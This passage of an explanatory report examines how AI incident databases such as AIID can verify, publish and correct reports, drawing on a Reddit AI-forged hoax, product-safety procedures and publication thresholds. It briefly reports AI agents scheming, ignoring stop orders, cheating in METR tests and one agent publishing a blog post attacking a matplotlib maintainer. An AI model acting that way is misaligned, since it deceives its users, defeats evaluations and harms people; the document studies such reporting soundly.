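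4. The commission normally publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it. A claim of inaccuracy can delay publication for up to five more days.
5. If the commission decides that a report is materially inaccurate, before or after publication, it corrects the report, removes it or declines to publish it. For a published report, it has seven business days to act on that decision.

The reporter's declaration is weak evidence, because someone filing a false report can also tick the box. The notice to the manufacturer is a stronger check, since the manufacturer is best able to spot a mistake, such as a model it never made, and the deadline prevents it from stalling. The commission does not guarantee that the reports are accurate, so it does not vouch for a report by publishing it.

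A company can sue if the commission rejects its objection. In 2012 a federal judge barred the commission from publishing a report that linked an infant's death to a company's product, because the judge found the report misleading. The company had sued under the name Company Doe, and much of the case was sealed. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the secrecy was unjustified. Lawsuits like this can make even a good procedure expensive to run.

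An AI database could copy the notice and the deadline. This would help most with reports that blame the wrong developer, since a company can usually say quickly whether a product is its own. It would not help with a cloned voice from an unknown source, because there would be nobody to notify. Staffing might be a bigger obstacle. AIID was adding about 50 incidents a month in mid-2026, and its two incident editors would have to judge every objection on top of their current work.

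Withholding the reporter's name would also protect people who report AI incidents less than it protects people who report faulty heaters. A developer that receives a quotation from a conversation can search its logs for the same words and find the account.

### Anonymous reporters

Most people who submit to AIID anonymously are probably passing on a news article, and an editor can read the article without knowing who sent it. Requiring names would discourage some of them and would barely help the editor judge whether the article is true.

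The case is different for an employee who knows that managers hid a safety test. If the employee has the test results, they may be strong enough evidence that the employee's name doesn't matter much. If the employee only remembers the test, readers need some reason to believe that this person worked there and could have known about it. But proving that to the people who run a database creates a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

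One solution is to make reports confidential rather than anonymous. NASA has run a system like this for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses and include their names and phone numbers. NASA's analysts can call them with questions, such as whether they were in the cockpit, before removing the identifying details and adding the report to the database. AI reporting would need an intermediary that employees trusted as much, and neither a developer nor a small volunteer project is an obvious choice.

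California's SB 53 is more limited. It protects certain employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Those reports go to the company's management, not the public.

Cryptography can show that reports come from different people without revealing who they are. With an anonymous credential, an employer or identity service certifies someone once, and that person can later prove that they hold a certificate without showing which one. A system can also derive a fixed pseudonym from each certificate, so that it recognises a second report from the same person. Alaska's block on repeat reports was a simpler form of this idea, but a careless copy of it could expose people's phone numbers. If the numbers were scrambled without a secret key, anyone who obtained the list could scramble all of the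 roughly ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches. Using a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

A credential would stop an employee from posing as fifty colleagues, but not from making a single false accusation. It also cannot hide details in the report that could identify the reporter. If only four people saw the safety test, managers can already guess that the reporter is one of them, and proof that the reporter works for the company adds little.

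Bieringer and colleagues would let people report incidents under a pseudonym or fully anonymously. Of the nine collections they compare, they mark only one, a set of 32 incidents, as using anonymous reports. In practice, journalists do much of the work of verifying anonymous sources. A journalist may meet an employee, check their work pass and agree not to print their name. When AIID files the article, its editors rely on that check, usually without being able to repeat it.

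## Checking a report against other evidence

An editor who cannot repeat a journalist's check may still find other evidence about the same event. Cross-checking means testing a report against evidence that the reporter did not supply or control. Other people's repetition of the reporter's claims does not count. For example, Atherton lists Incident 1299 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a case in which body camera footage reportedly contradicted an immigration agent's account of using force, which was purportedly written with ChatGPT. Whoever wrote the account did not control what the camera recorded.

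A cluster system can check very little automatically. It can compare a report with the phone's location history, but the reporter controls the phone, so the history isn't independent evidence. It can also look up the type of venue and reject a visit to a library at three in the morning. Further checks need a person, such as a health official who could confirm the test result, ask a restaurant for its bookings, or find out whether other guests later tested positive. If a real cluster would give each guest a 10 percent chance of infection, and thirty guests take a reliable test, the chance that all thirty are negative is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Thirty negative results would therefore cast serious doubt on the cluster, but only after the warning had gone out.

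An AIID editor has more time and far more to look at, including court files, company statements, archived web pages and other witnesses.

### How AIID ranks its sources

Atherton and McGregor rank sources for opening a record in this order: public documents, independent journalism, specialist or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere, and first-hand social media posts. They also name something to avoid at each level, such as official documents that ordinary readers cannot obtain or understand, paywalled articles with an equally good free alternative, and screenshots that nobody can trace to their origin. Among sources of similar quality, they prefer the earliest one outside a paywall.

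This ranking helps editors decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what is true. A court filing is in the top category even if it contains only one side's allegations. Atherton and McGregor therefore give editors separate questions to ask about each source. Does it establish that AI was involved, for example through an admission or a technical description? Does it establish a specific harm and support the date? Will it still be available later? Does it come from someone with a stake in the dispute? They point out that an institution's own document can be authoritative about what the institution did while also protecting it from blame. A journalist is more independent, but may have had only partial access or relied on anonymous sources. The strongest records often combine institutional documents and journalism.

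Editors who use AI tools must also open the source behind any quotation, citation, date or link that a tool gives them. Before deciding that an incident is new, they must search the database under likely names and aliases. They must check that a source says an image was AI-generated, not just that someone suspected it. They must keep their inferences separate from what the source reports, confirm that each company or person is in the correct field, and compare the finished title and description with the source.

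Editors who follow these rules compare the record with its source. They would catch a quotation that a chatbot had made up, but they could follow every rule and still publish an accurate summary of a hoax. The guide's advice on confirmation bias is more useful against hoaxes, because editors who follow it ask what evidence would change their classification and look for contrary reporting.

### The food-delivery hoax

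In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food delivery company. According to the post, the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and stopped offering better-paid orders to those who accepted every $3 order late at night. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that the post received 86,000 upvotes and that a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

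The post alone would have been a poor basis for an AIID record because it named no company, date or driver, and an editor would probably have found no specific event in it. The user then supplied most of what was missing. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the user sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning the user sent an 18-page paper, dated October 14, 2024, with "Confidential" on every page. It purported to come from a behavioural economics group at Uber and described the AI system behind the score.

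Everything in these files came from the same anonymous person, even though an editor would have found a company, a date and a mechanism in a document that looked like a primary source.

The paper fooled Newton at first. It was full of charts and formulas, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. Oddly for a technical paper, it supported every accusation in the original post, including some unrelated to the scoring system. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help explain it, and the user replied, "Not really". Even if the user had named someone, that person's word would have been weak corroboration, because a hoaxer can choose an accomplice.

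Newton then found evidence that the user did not control. Google's image generator adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to its pictures, and Google's chatbot Gemini can detect it. When Newton uploaded the user's picture of the badge, Gemini reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. The user presumably did not know about the watermark. Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who pointed out various mistakes. The engineer explained that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not write down sinister plans to exploit people and evade regulators.

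Newton finally asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The user said goodbye and deleted the account a few hours later. That refusal was much weaker evidence than the watermark, since a real whistleblower might also have refused. Not finding a watermark would have meant little, because a forger can use an image generator that doesn't add one.

Elissa Welle of The Verge also investigated, and ran the 586-word post through several AI detectors and chatbots. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude classified it as likely AI-generated, ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Even if all the tools had agreed, the result would not have shown that the accusations were false, because a real employee might use a chatbot to disguise their writing style. The forged badge was stronger evidence against the user's account, because the user had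 offered it as proof.

TechYes carries a copy of Welle's article titled *Viral reddit delivery app ai scam*, and Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* summarises it, so an editor who found all three would still have evidence from only one investigation.

AI tools can also lead an editor to reject true evidence. Atherton lists a case in which the chatbot Grok reportedly called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. In another, Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified an authentic photo of a graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster. The photo was taken after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

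Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the accusations. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) quotes a DoorDash executive calling the alleged practices "antithetical to how DoorDash operates". The denials alone were weak evidence.

Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave this hoax's allegations credibility before others revealed the forgeries. The Verge itself had published a short post asking readers which company they thought the allegations were about. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* reports that this post was still up, without an update, after Welle's article appeared. An editor who found only the short post would have had a link from a respected outlet but no reporting to support the allegations.

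### Whether the databases listed it

AIID seems to have recorded neither the accusation nor the hoax by the end of July 2026. Neither appears in Atherton's lists of incidents added from November 2025 to January 2026 and from May to July 2026, and his thematic summary of the February to April additions mentions neither. Perhaps nobody submitted the story, so its absence doesn't show that AIID's checks worked.

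The hoax might itself have qualified as an incident, like other AI forgeries that AIID has recorded. One was an AI-generated hoax about a missing boy scout. In another, someone used a ChatGPT-generated image of a homeless man who didn't exist to support false reports of burglary and sexual battery in Florida. In a third, a purportedly AI-generated image prompted an emergency investigation of a nonexistent fire at a South African school.

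The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also treats forgeries this way. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake Police Document Spreads Misinformation in Romania* (2026) covers a fake police report that circulated after protests that January. The monitor collects news automatically, so it may well have picked up the delivery hoax too.

### Incidents collected from X

Some researchers have searched for AI incidents on social media, where usually no journalist has checked the reports first. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not want. They also included related behaviour, such as an AI agent ignoring an order to stop. Their data covers October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

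| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI alongside misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model told to keep borderline cases | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring by Claude Opus 4.6, with at least 5 out of 9 needed to pass | 895 posts |
| Merging of posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

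The researchers knew that users might post fake screenshots, exaggerate what happened, mistake ordinary errors for scheming, or pass off experiments as normal use. They therefore told the scoring model to mark down jokes, adverts and posts with unclear context, and to choose the lower score when unsure. If it could not tell scheming from an ordinary error, it was to assume an error.

These precautions probably remove many bad reports, but they don't check the reports against other evidence. The model receives only what the poster chose to publish, so a competent forgery would pass. Screenshots can be very persuasive. In AIID's Incident 1379, a Florida woman reportedly went to jail after her former boyfriend submitted a screenshot of text messages he had allegedly fabricated with AI.

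Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts and nine language models scored each post, with each model scoring it three times. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The model apparently reads a post much as an expert would, but the experts judged the same screenshots, so the test could not reveal how many were fake.

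Some posts linked to shared chats instead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that users cannot doctor these, but a user can still stage the conversation.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored 5. That score requires clear evidence of misbehaviour but allows partial evidence, a minor incident or some doubts about credibility. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 is one of the easiest to cross-check because several people could describe it from different positions. An AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected it. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not include writing such a post. Even so, Ars Technica published a partly false article about the incident, which presented purportedly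 AI-generated text as direct quotations from Shambaugh, and later retracted it. AIID has separate records for the agent's behaviour and the article.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening increased by a factor of only 1.7. If the same share of incidents was false in both months, removing the false ones would leave the ratio at 4.9.

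False reports could explain the extra growth only if they had become far more common. Suppose all 65 incidents in the first month were real, and real incidents then grew only as fast as the screened posts. The last month would then have had about 111 real incidents, and the other 208, or 65 percent, would have been false or mistaken. A few pranksters could not have produced that many, but a trend of posting staged screenshots might have.

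Fabrication therefore probably does not explain the whole trend, but the trend does not establish that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. Several companies released new agents during those months, and more people were using them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in use or reporting could explain the rise. They compare their collection to the Yellow Card scheme for drug side effects.

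### Incidents reported by developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a much smaller catalogue from sources closer to the events. By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents. Of these, 21 were in the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post.

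An outsider would find it very hard to plant a false report in this catalogue. METR has the transcripts of its own tests, and developers usually have little reason to invent misconduct by their products. The greater danger is that true incidents are missing. METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies failed to notice or did not disclose, and the public descriptions often contain very little information. METR also found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

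METR's 44 cases are individually more trustworthy than the 698 incidents from X, but most involve a few companies' models, and many come from tests. METR's count is therefore no better than the count from X as a measure of how often incidents happen.

The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases. That is reassuring about the logs in these cases, but a case in which the agent did erase the evidence would be less likely to end up in the catalogue.

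### Logs and reproduction

Logs can settle a dispute when even a large number of witness reports can't. In 2019, an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares petitioned the US road safety agency to investigate sudden acceleration in its cars. The petition initially cited 127 complaints from owners, including reports of 110 crashes. The agency rejected the petition in January 2021. In every case where it had data from the car, it concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

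Accepting the claim after a threshold number of reports would have failed badly here, because more than a hundred people had complained about the same fault in the same company's cars. Most were probably sincere. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake feels the car surge forward and believes they are braking. Different drivers can make this mistake independently, so agreement among them is poor evidence of a fault in the car. The logs also made the petitioner's motive largely irrelevant, so the agency did not have to decide whether an investor with money at stake was honest.

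Logs can be wrong too, particularly if the suspected fault could affect what they record. In 2023 the agency received another petition, based on the claim that a drop in battery voltage could cause the car to accelerate by itself. If a fault like that also altered the recorded pedal position, the log would wrongly indicate driver error. Video of the driver's feet would be better evidence, but few cars record it.

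US rules require carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading a car's crash recorder is commercially available, so an owner can have the data read without relying on the manufacturer's account. Chatbot users have no equivalent way to get the developer's logs, though they may be able to download their own conversations. An AIID editor can ask the developer for the logs but can't compel their release, as a court sometimes can.

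Independent investigators might do more. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a report published in May 2026. METR has since called for independent investigations of agent misbehaviour to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A similar investigator could examine a user's complaint about a chatbot, with the user's consent. But the companies cooperated with METR voluntarily, and they might be less willing to share their logs when an investigation of an injury could lead to a lawsuit.

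Without logs, an editor can give the chatbot the same prompt and see whether it produces the reported answer. But most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 1 percent of the time when asked a certain question. An editor who asked it 100 times would have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the advice. It would take about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

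Even 300 safe answers would not disprove the report. An answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations will still reach many users of a popular chatbot, but an editor is very unlikely to reproduce it. The developer may also have changed the model since the conversation.

A successful attempt to reproduce the answer is more informative, though it shows only that the chatbot could have given that answer, not that it did. If a new account with no saved instructions receives the same dangerous advice on the second try, the user probably didn't need to stage the exchange.

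### What checking costs

A forger can now produce evidence much faster than anyone can check it. Newton estimates that AI could generate the 18-page paper within minutes and the badge within seconds, whereas he spent parts of two days on the story. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told him the hoax had taken time away from real leads. Mantzarlis assumed it was a prank, but noted that Russian influence operations also use bogus leads to distract the media.

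The curl project makes widely used software for transferring data over the internet. A small team reviews reports of security flaws, and until January 2026 the project paid for valid reports. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI-generated "slop" and that only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability. One report had described a flaw in a function that did not exist.

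According to Stenberg, each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in twenty is valid, the team spends 28 to 228 hours rejecting nineteen invalid reports for every valid one.

The project began asking people whether they had used AI and banned those who submitted slop. When that was not enough, it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to submit poorly researched claims. By spring, he said that obvious slop had declined but the number of reports was growing, and many of them were good. Better AI tools had also made real flaws easier to find, and the team still had to check every report.

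A flood of false reports would be harder for AIID to manage than for curl. A curl developer can usually check a reported flaw by running the program, but an AIID editor cannot rerun a conversation that took place last month on someone else's account. AIID also pays nothing for submissions, so it could not discourage false ones by withdrawing a reward. If it received 100 fabricated reports a month and each took an hour to reject, its two incident editors would each lose more than a week of work every month.

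Accepting reports without checking them can also cause harm. Atherton lists a case in which a security company's AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to an online business's web domains being blocked.

Editors can save time by starting with the quickest check that could settle whether a report is genuine. A submitter who claims that a lawsuit exists should be able to provide a court case number, which takes a minute or two to look up. Newton read all 18 pages of the forged paper before he tested the badge, although the test took only a single upload.

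## What to publish when a report cannot be settled

Some reports remain doubtful after an editor has made every feasible check. One reason, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), is that public databases contain no activity logs or details of the systems involved. The editor must then decide what to publish without knowing whether the report is true, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

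An exposure alert, true or false, is out of date after a week or two. An incident record stays online indefinitely, and researchers may cite and count it years after the event. A false alert therefore does many people a little harm for a short time, while a false record can keep harming whoever it names and misleading anyone who counts it.

### Where a false record goes

Suppose the AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes the invented transcript in which a chatbot tells a user with diabetes to stop taking insulin. The title says that the chatbot "reportedly" gave this advice.

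MIT's AI Incident Tracker would probably pick up the record. It covers about 1,600 AIID incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker uses a language model to assign each incident a type of risk and score the severity of the harm, based on the attached source reports. The model's input may therefore not include the word "reportedly" from AIID's own title. Users can also list the most severe incidents first, and because hoaxes tend to be about severe harm, they may appear near the top.

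The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this kind of classification on ten incidents. Two experts classified each incident separately and then agreed on an answer. After the team clarified one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the agreed answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other. But the experts were told to use only the attached reports, so both they and the model could have classified a well-made hoax as a real event. The experts also didn't agree much about severity, scoring 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement.

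The false record would also add one to the annual total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, reports AIID totals of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeats both numbers. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its totals from the AI Index, not directly from AIID. In March 2026 its page still showed data from April 2025, so it would have missed any correction AIID made in between.

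One false record barely affects a total as large as the 362 records for 2025. If all the 2024 records were true, 129 of the 2025 records would have to be false for there to have been no increase. A false record affects narrower counts much more. Mengesha and colleagues found only six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm in AIID for 2025, so a single hoax could have made up a sixth of them.

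A false record can also invalidate the lower bound that Mengesha and colleagues draw from recorded harms. They accept that a database may overcount some incidents, but argue that so much harm goes unreported that the total is still a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This argument is convincing for common harms but less so for a rare one, where a false record might be the only record. In their self-harm example, the lower bound hardly mattered because it was far below their best estimate, but they note that it will matter more as records become more complete.

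Other researchers use the records as data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations respond to incidents, using 9,705 news articles from three collections, including AIID. A few hoaxes would make little difference to that classification. But *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) also mentions risk assessments in healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring, and one vivid record might sway someone choosing a chatbot for a hospital.

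### Who a false record hurts

If the insulin hoax names a start-up that makes chatbots for clinics, losing a few customers could ruin the company, and it might never find out why they left. A large company would hardly notice one more record. AIID has a page for each company that counts its incidents, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may reflect a wide range of products or old tagging habits rather than fault.

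The most visible company may also take the blame for someone else's system. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, TIME, 2026), Atherton says that Meta gets implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, although the news reports don't identify the tools the scammers used. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

A published hoax also harms readers. A safety team might spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist, and a patient might stop using a chatbot that was helping. If the hoax is later exposed, every company in the database can cite it to dismiss the next true report about itself. A prompt, visible correction would limit this damage, since readers mostly want to know that the editors fix their mistakes.

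### When a true report is rejected

Suppose the chatbot really did tell the user to stop taking insulin, and an editor who remembers the food-delivery hoax rejects the report. The fault stays in the product, and another user may follow the same advice. The person who reported it, who has been in hospital, now looks like a liar. Others who had the same experience may decide not to report it.

Rejecting a true report is harder to notice than publishing a false one. A company named in a false record has good reason to complain, but when a true report is rejected, the only person who might complain is the one who submitted it. An editor who learns only from complaints will therefore become too cautious about publishing.

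A company's denial can be wrong even when the company has all the data. For years the UK's Post Office insisted that its Horizon accounting software was reliable, while people running its branches reported shortfalls they could not explain. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the software could have caused such shortfalls. Horizon was not an AI system, but a chatbot's developer similarly holds the logs and has a reason to defend its product.

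Once people know that realistic fakes are common, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend." A genuine screenshot of a chatbot is even easier to dismiss, because anyone can fake one. An unconvinced editor can say that the evidence is insufficient without calling the report fake, which leaves the reporter free to come back with more evidence.

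### A rule for publishing

Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, C_F the cost of publishing a false record, and C_M the cost of missing a true one. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, because it does harm only if the report is false. Rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Publishing is the cheaper choice if

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

AIID does not use this formula, which is simply the standard way to choose between two options under uncertainty.

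If the insulin report names a small company, and the editor thinks a false record would do three times as much harm as a missed true one, the claim must have a probability of being true above 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, to be published. In the earlier example of independent reports, the claim was 31 percent likely to be true after one report and 88 percent after three, so the editor would reject it after one report and publish it after three.

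If the chatbot has a million users and may still be giving the advice, the editor might instead consider missing a true report four times as bad as publishing a false record. The bar falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, and a single report is enough. The editor would then be publishing an accusation that is probably false. That is normal for a warning that requires little of people, such as an exposure alert recommending a test. It is harder to defend for a permanent record with a company's name on it. The editor could protect users with less harm by first telling the developer or a regulator privately, an option the formula leaves out.

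The formula also doesn't show the disagreement over whose harm counts. The company bears most of C_F and future users bear most of C_M, so they would set different thresholds. Neither harm is easy to measure, but the formula is still useful because editors who apply it have to state how much worse they think one mistake is than the other.

### The same check at different base rates

Suppose AIID receives 1,000 submissions, of which 20 are fake. A check catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine reports. Then someone sends 1,000 more fakes.

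| | 20 fakes | 1,020 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports submitted | 980 | 980 |
| Fakes rejected | 18 | 918 |
| Genuine reports rejected | 49 | 49 |
| Fakes that get through | 2 | 102 |
| Share of accepted reports that are fake | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| Share of rejected reports that are genuine | 73% | 5% |

With 20 fake reports, the check rejects 18 of them along with 49 true reports. A report that fails the check therefore has a 73 percent chance (49/67) of being genuine. Under the publication rule, automatic rejection makes sense only if publishing a false record does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as missing a true one.

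With 1,020 fakes, a report that fails the check is almost certainly fake, and rejecting it is reasonable under most views of how harmful each kind of error is. But 102 fakes still pass, so nearly one in ten accepted reports is false. The check was too strict before the flood of fakes and is now too weak, although its accuracy has not changed.

In quiet times, reviewers should look more closely at a report that fails the check rather than reject it. At an hour per report, one person could review 67 reports in less than two weeks, but the 967 reports during the flood would take about six months.

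The second column also assumes that the new fakes are no harder to catch than the old ones, which may be too optimistic if the person writing them can see which submissions succeed. AIID's editors don't know which column is closer to their situation, because nobody has measured the share of submissions that are fake. The lack of documented hoaxes suggests the share is low.

### Options between publishing and rejecting

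Careful wording reduces C_F, so editors can publish on weaker evidence. AIID, which does not judge every claim, already uses "allegedly" and "reportedly" for disputed facts. Atherton and McGregor also give rules for wording claims with stronger evidence. If a company admits the event, editors state it directly but stay cautious about any disputed cause or harm. If a court or regulator finds a violation, editors state the finding. If a case settles without an admission, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

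But "reportedly" can describe a claim from an anonymous post or from a detailed investigation, so a reader who sees only the title cannot tell which one the editor had.

A confidence label can be more precise. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, with 457 records labelled high confidence and 30 medium. A record can get the medium label if the original source is unavailable and a secondary report supports the event. The label therefore measures how close the evidence is to the event, not how likely the event is to have happened.

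Kumar and colleagues also mark 113 records in which it is debatable whether the AI agent itself acted. Among the records in which they judged that an agent had acted, 33 percent involved actual harm and not just a demonstration of what could go wrong. Depending on how they reassigned the debatable records, this figure could be as low as 27 percent or as high as 42 percent. Researchers can calculate such a range when doubt is recorded as a label, but not when it is expressed only by an adverb in a title.

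AIID has had a similar, optional set of classifications that marked each technical cause as "known" or "potential". It covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents, and it did not grade how certain it was that the incident itself had happened. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty about facts that editors could not establish.

Editors can also hold a report back. Kumar and colleagues keep a separate list of 52 leads that have no retrievable source and leave them out of all statistics. This avoids accusing anyone on weak evidence, but other witnesses can't add to a report they can't see. If editors don't set a date to review the report again, the hold can also become a rejection that nobody has to explain.

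A right of reply would involve the company named in a report, which is the party most likely to spot a mistake. SaferProducts.gov asks manufacturers for comments before it publishes. AIID's guide has no such step, though AIID's editors can attach a company's response afterwards. If a company calls a report fake, the editor can print the denial beside the claim and ask for the evidence behind it. This is fairer to both sides than letting the denial determine whether the record appears.

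Even so, some records will turn out to be wrong. Atherton and McGregor have a rule for reversed reporting, such as when a forensic report behind a story proves to be a forgery. Editors should stop adding material or revise the record to show the doubt, and should not keep a confident claim about AI merely because an earlier source made it. If nothing still supports the AI's role, they may need to reclassify or remove the record.

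The guide also tells editors to correct errors transparently, but it makes dated notes about later developments optional. Someone who cited the insulin record in March might return in June and find a different description with no explanation. A required dated note for each reversal would take an editor a minute or two to write.

Removing a record takes the accusation off the site and lowers AIID's total, but copies remain in other datasets and papers, and a missing page gives readers of those copies no reason to doubt them. It would be better to keep the incident number with a short notice saying when the editors withdrew the record and that they did so because its main source was a forgery. The notice could leave out the company's name so that a search for the company no longer brings up the hoax.

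### Whether readers and software keep the qualifications

AIID's definition of an incident includes the word "alleged", but others often omit it when they describe the database. Stanford HAI calls AIID a repository of cases where AI systems "have caused or nearly caused harm". Our World in Data gives as examples fatal accidents and wrongful arrests "caused by AI systems". *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes incident databases as capturing "what actually happened", although it also quotes the definition with "alleged" included.

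These sources do keep other warnings. Stanford HAI notes that AIID favours English-language media and that totals for past years change, and Our World in Data notes that the true number of incidents is probably higher. The warnings about language and undercounting concern missing incidents, not records that may be false. The MIT AI Risk Initiative comes closer, cautioning that reports vary in reliability and that trends in its tracker are only indicative.

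No experiment seems to have tested whether people who read an AIID title notice "allegedly" or remember it a week later. Professional researchers wrote the descriptions above, so ordinary readers may well do worse.

An anonymous allegation and a court's finding each add one to an incident count, so the count does not show which incidents are only alleged. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of the gaps in coverage. Suppose one chatbot has 20 incidents and 100 million users, and another has 5 incidents and 1 million users. The first has four times as many incidents but only a twenty-fifth as many per user. Even that comparison would be unreliable if journalists paid more attention to one company than to the other.

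Readers often explain a rising count in their own way. Help Net Security writes that the increase reflects a broader presence of AI systems. Booth includes Atherton's warning that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. No one can tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

Software can also drop the hedges from a report. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested tools that store facts from conversations for AI agents to use later. In invented scenarios, two such products rewrote tentative remarks about a person's access rights as plain facts, and the agents then acted on them. When the agents received the wording directly, "probably" usually made them more cautious, but most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a plain assertion. Adding an "unverified" tag helped only some of the time. The agents made correct decisions when they had a second, reliable source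 to check against.

These tests were small and artificial, they covered access rights rather than incident records, and some of the models were already old. They are still a reason not to rely on "reportedly" to mark a claim as unconfirmed when a machine will read it. AIID could add a separate field for whether a record rests on an allegation, an admission or an official finding, or whether the editors have withdrawn it. The MIT tracker could then leave out withdrawn records, and the AI Index could report official findings separately, without anyone having to infer a record's status from its wording.
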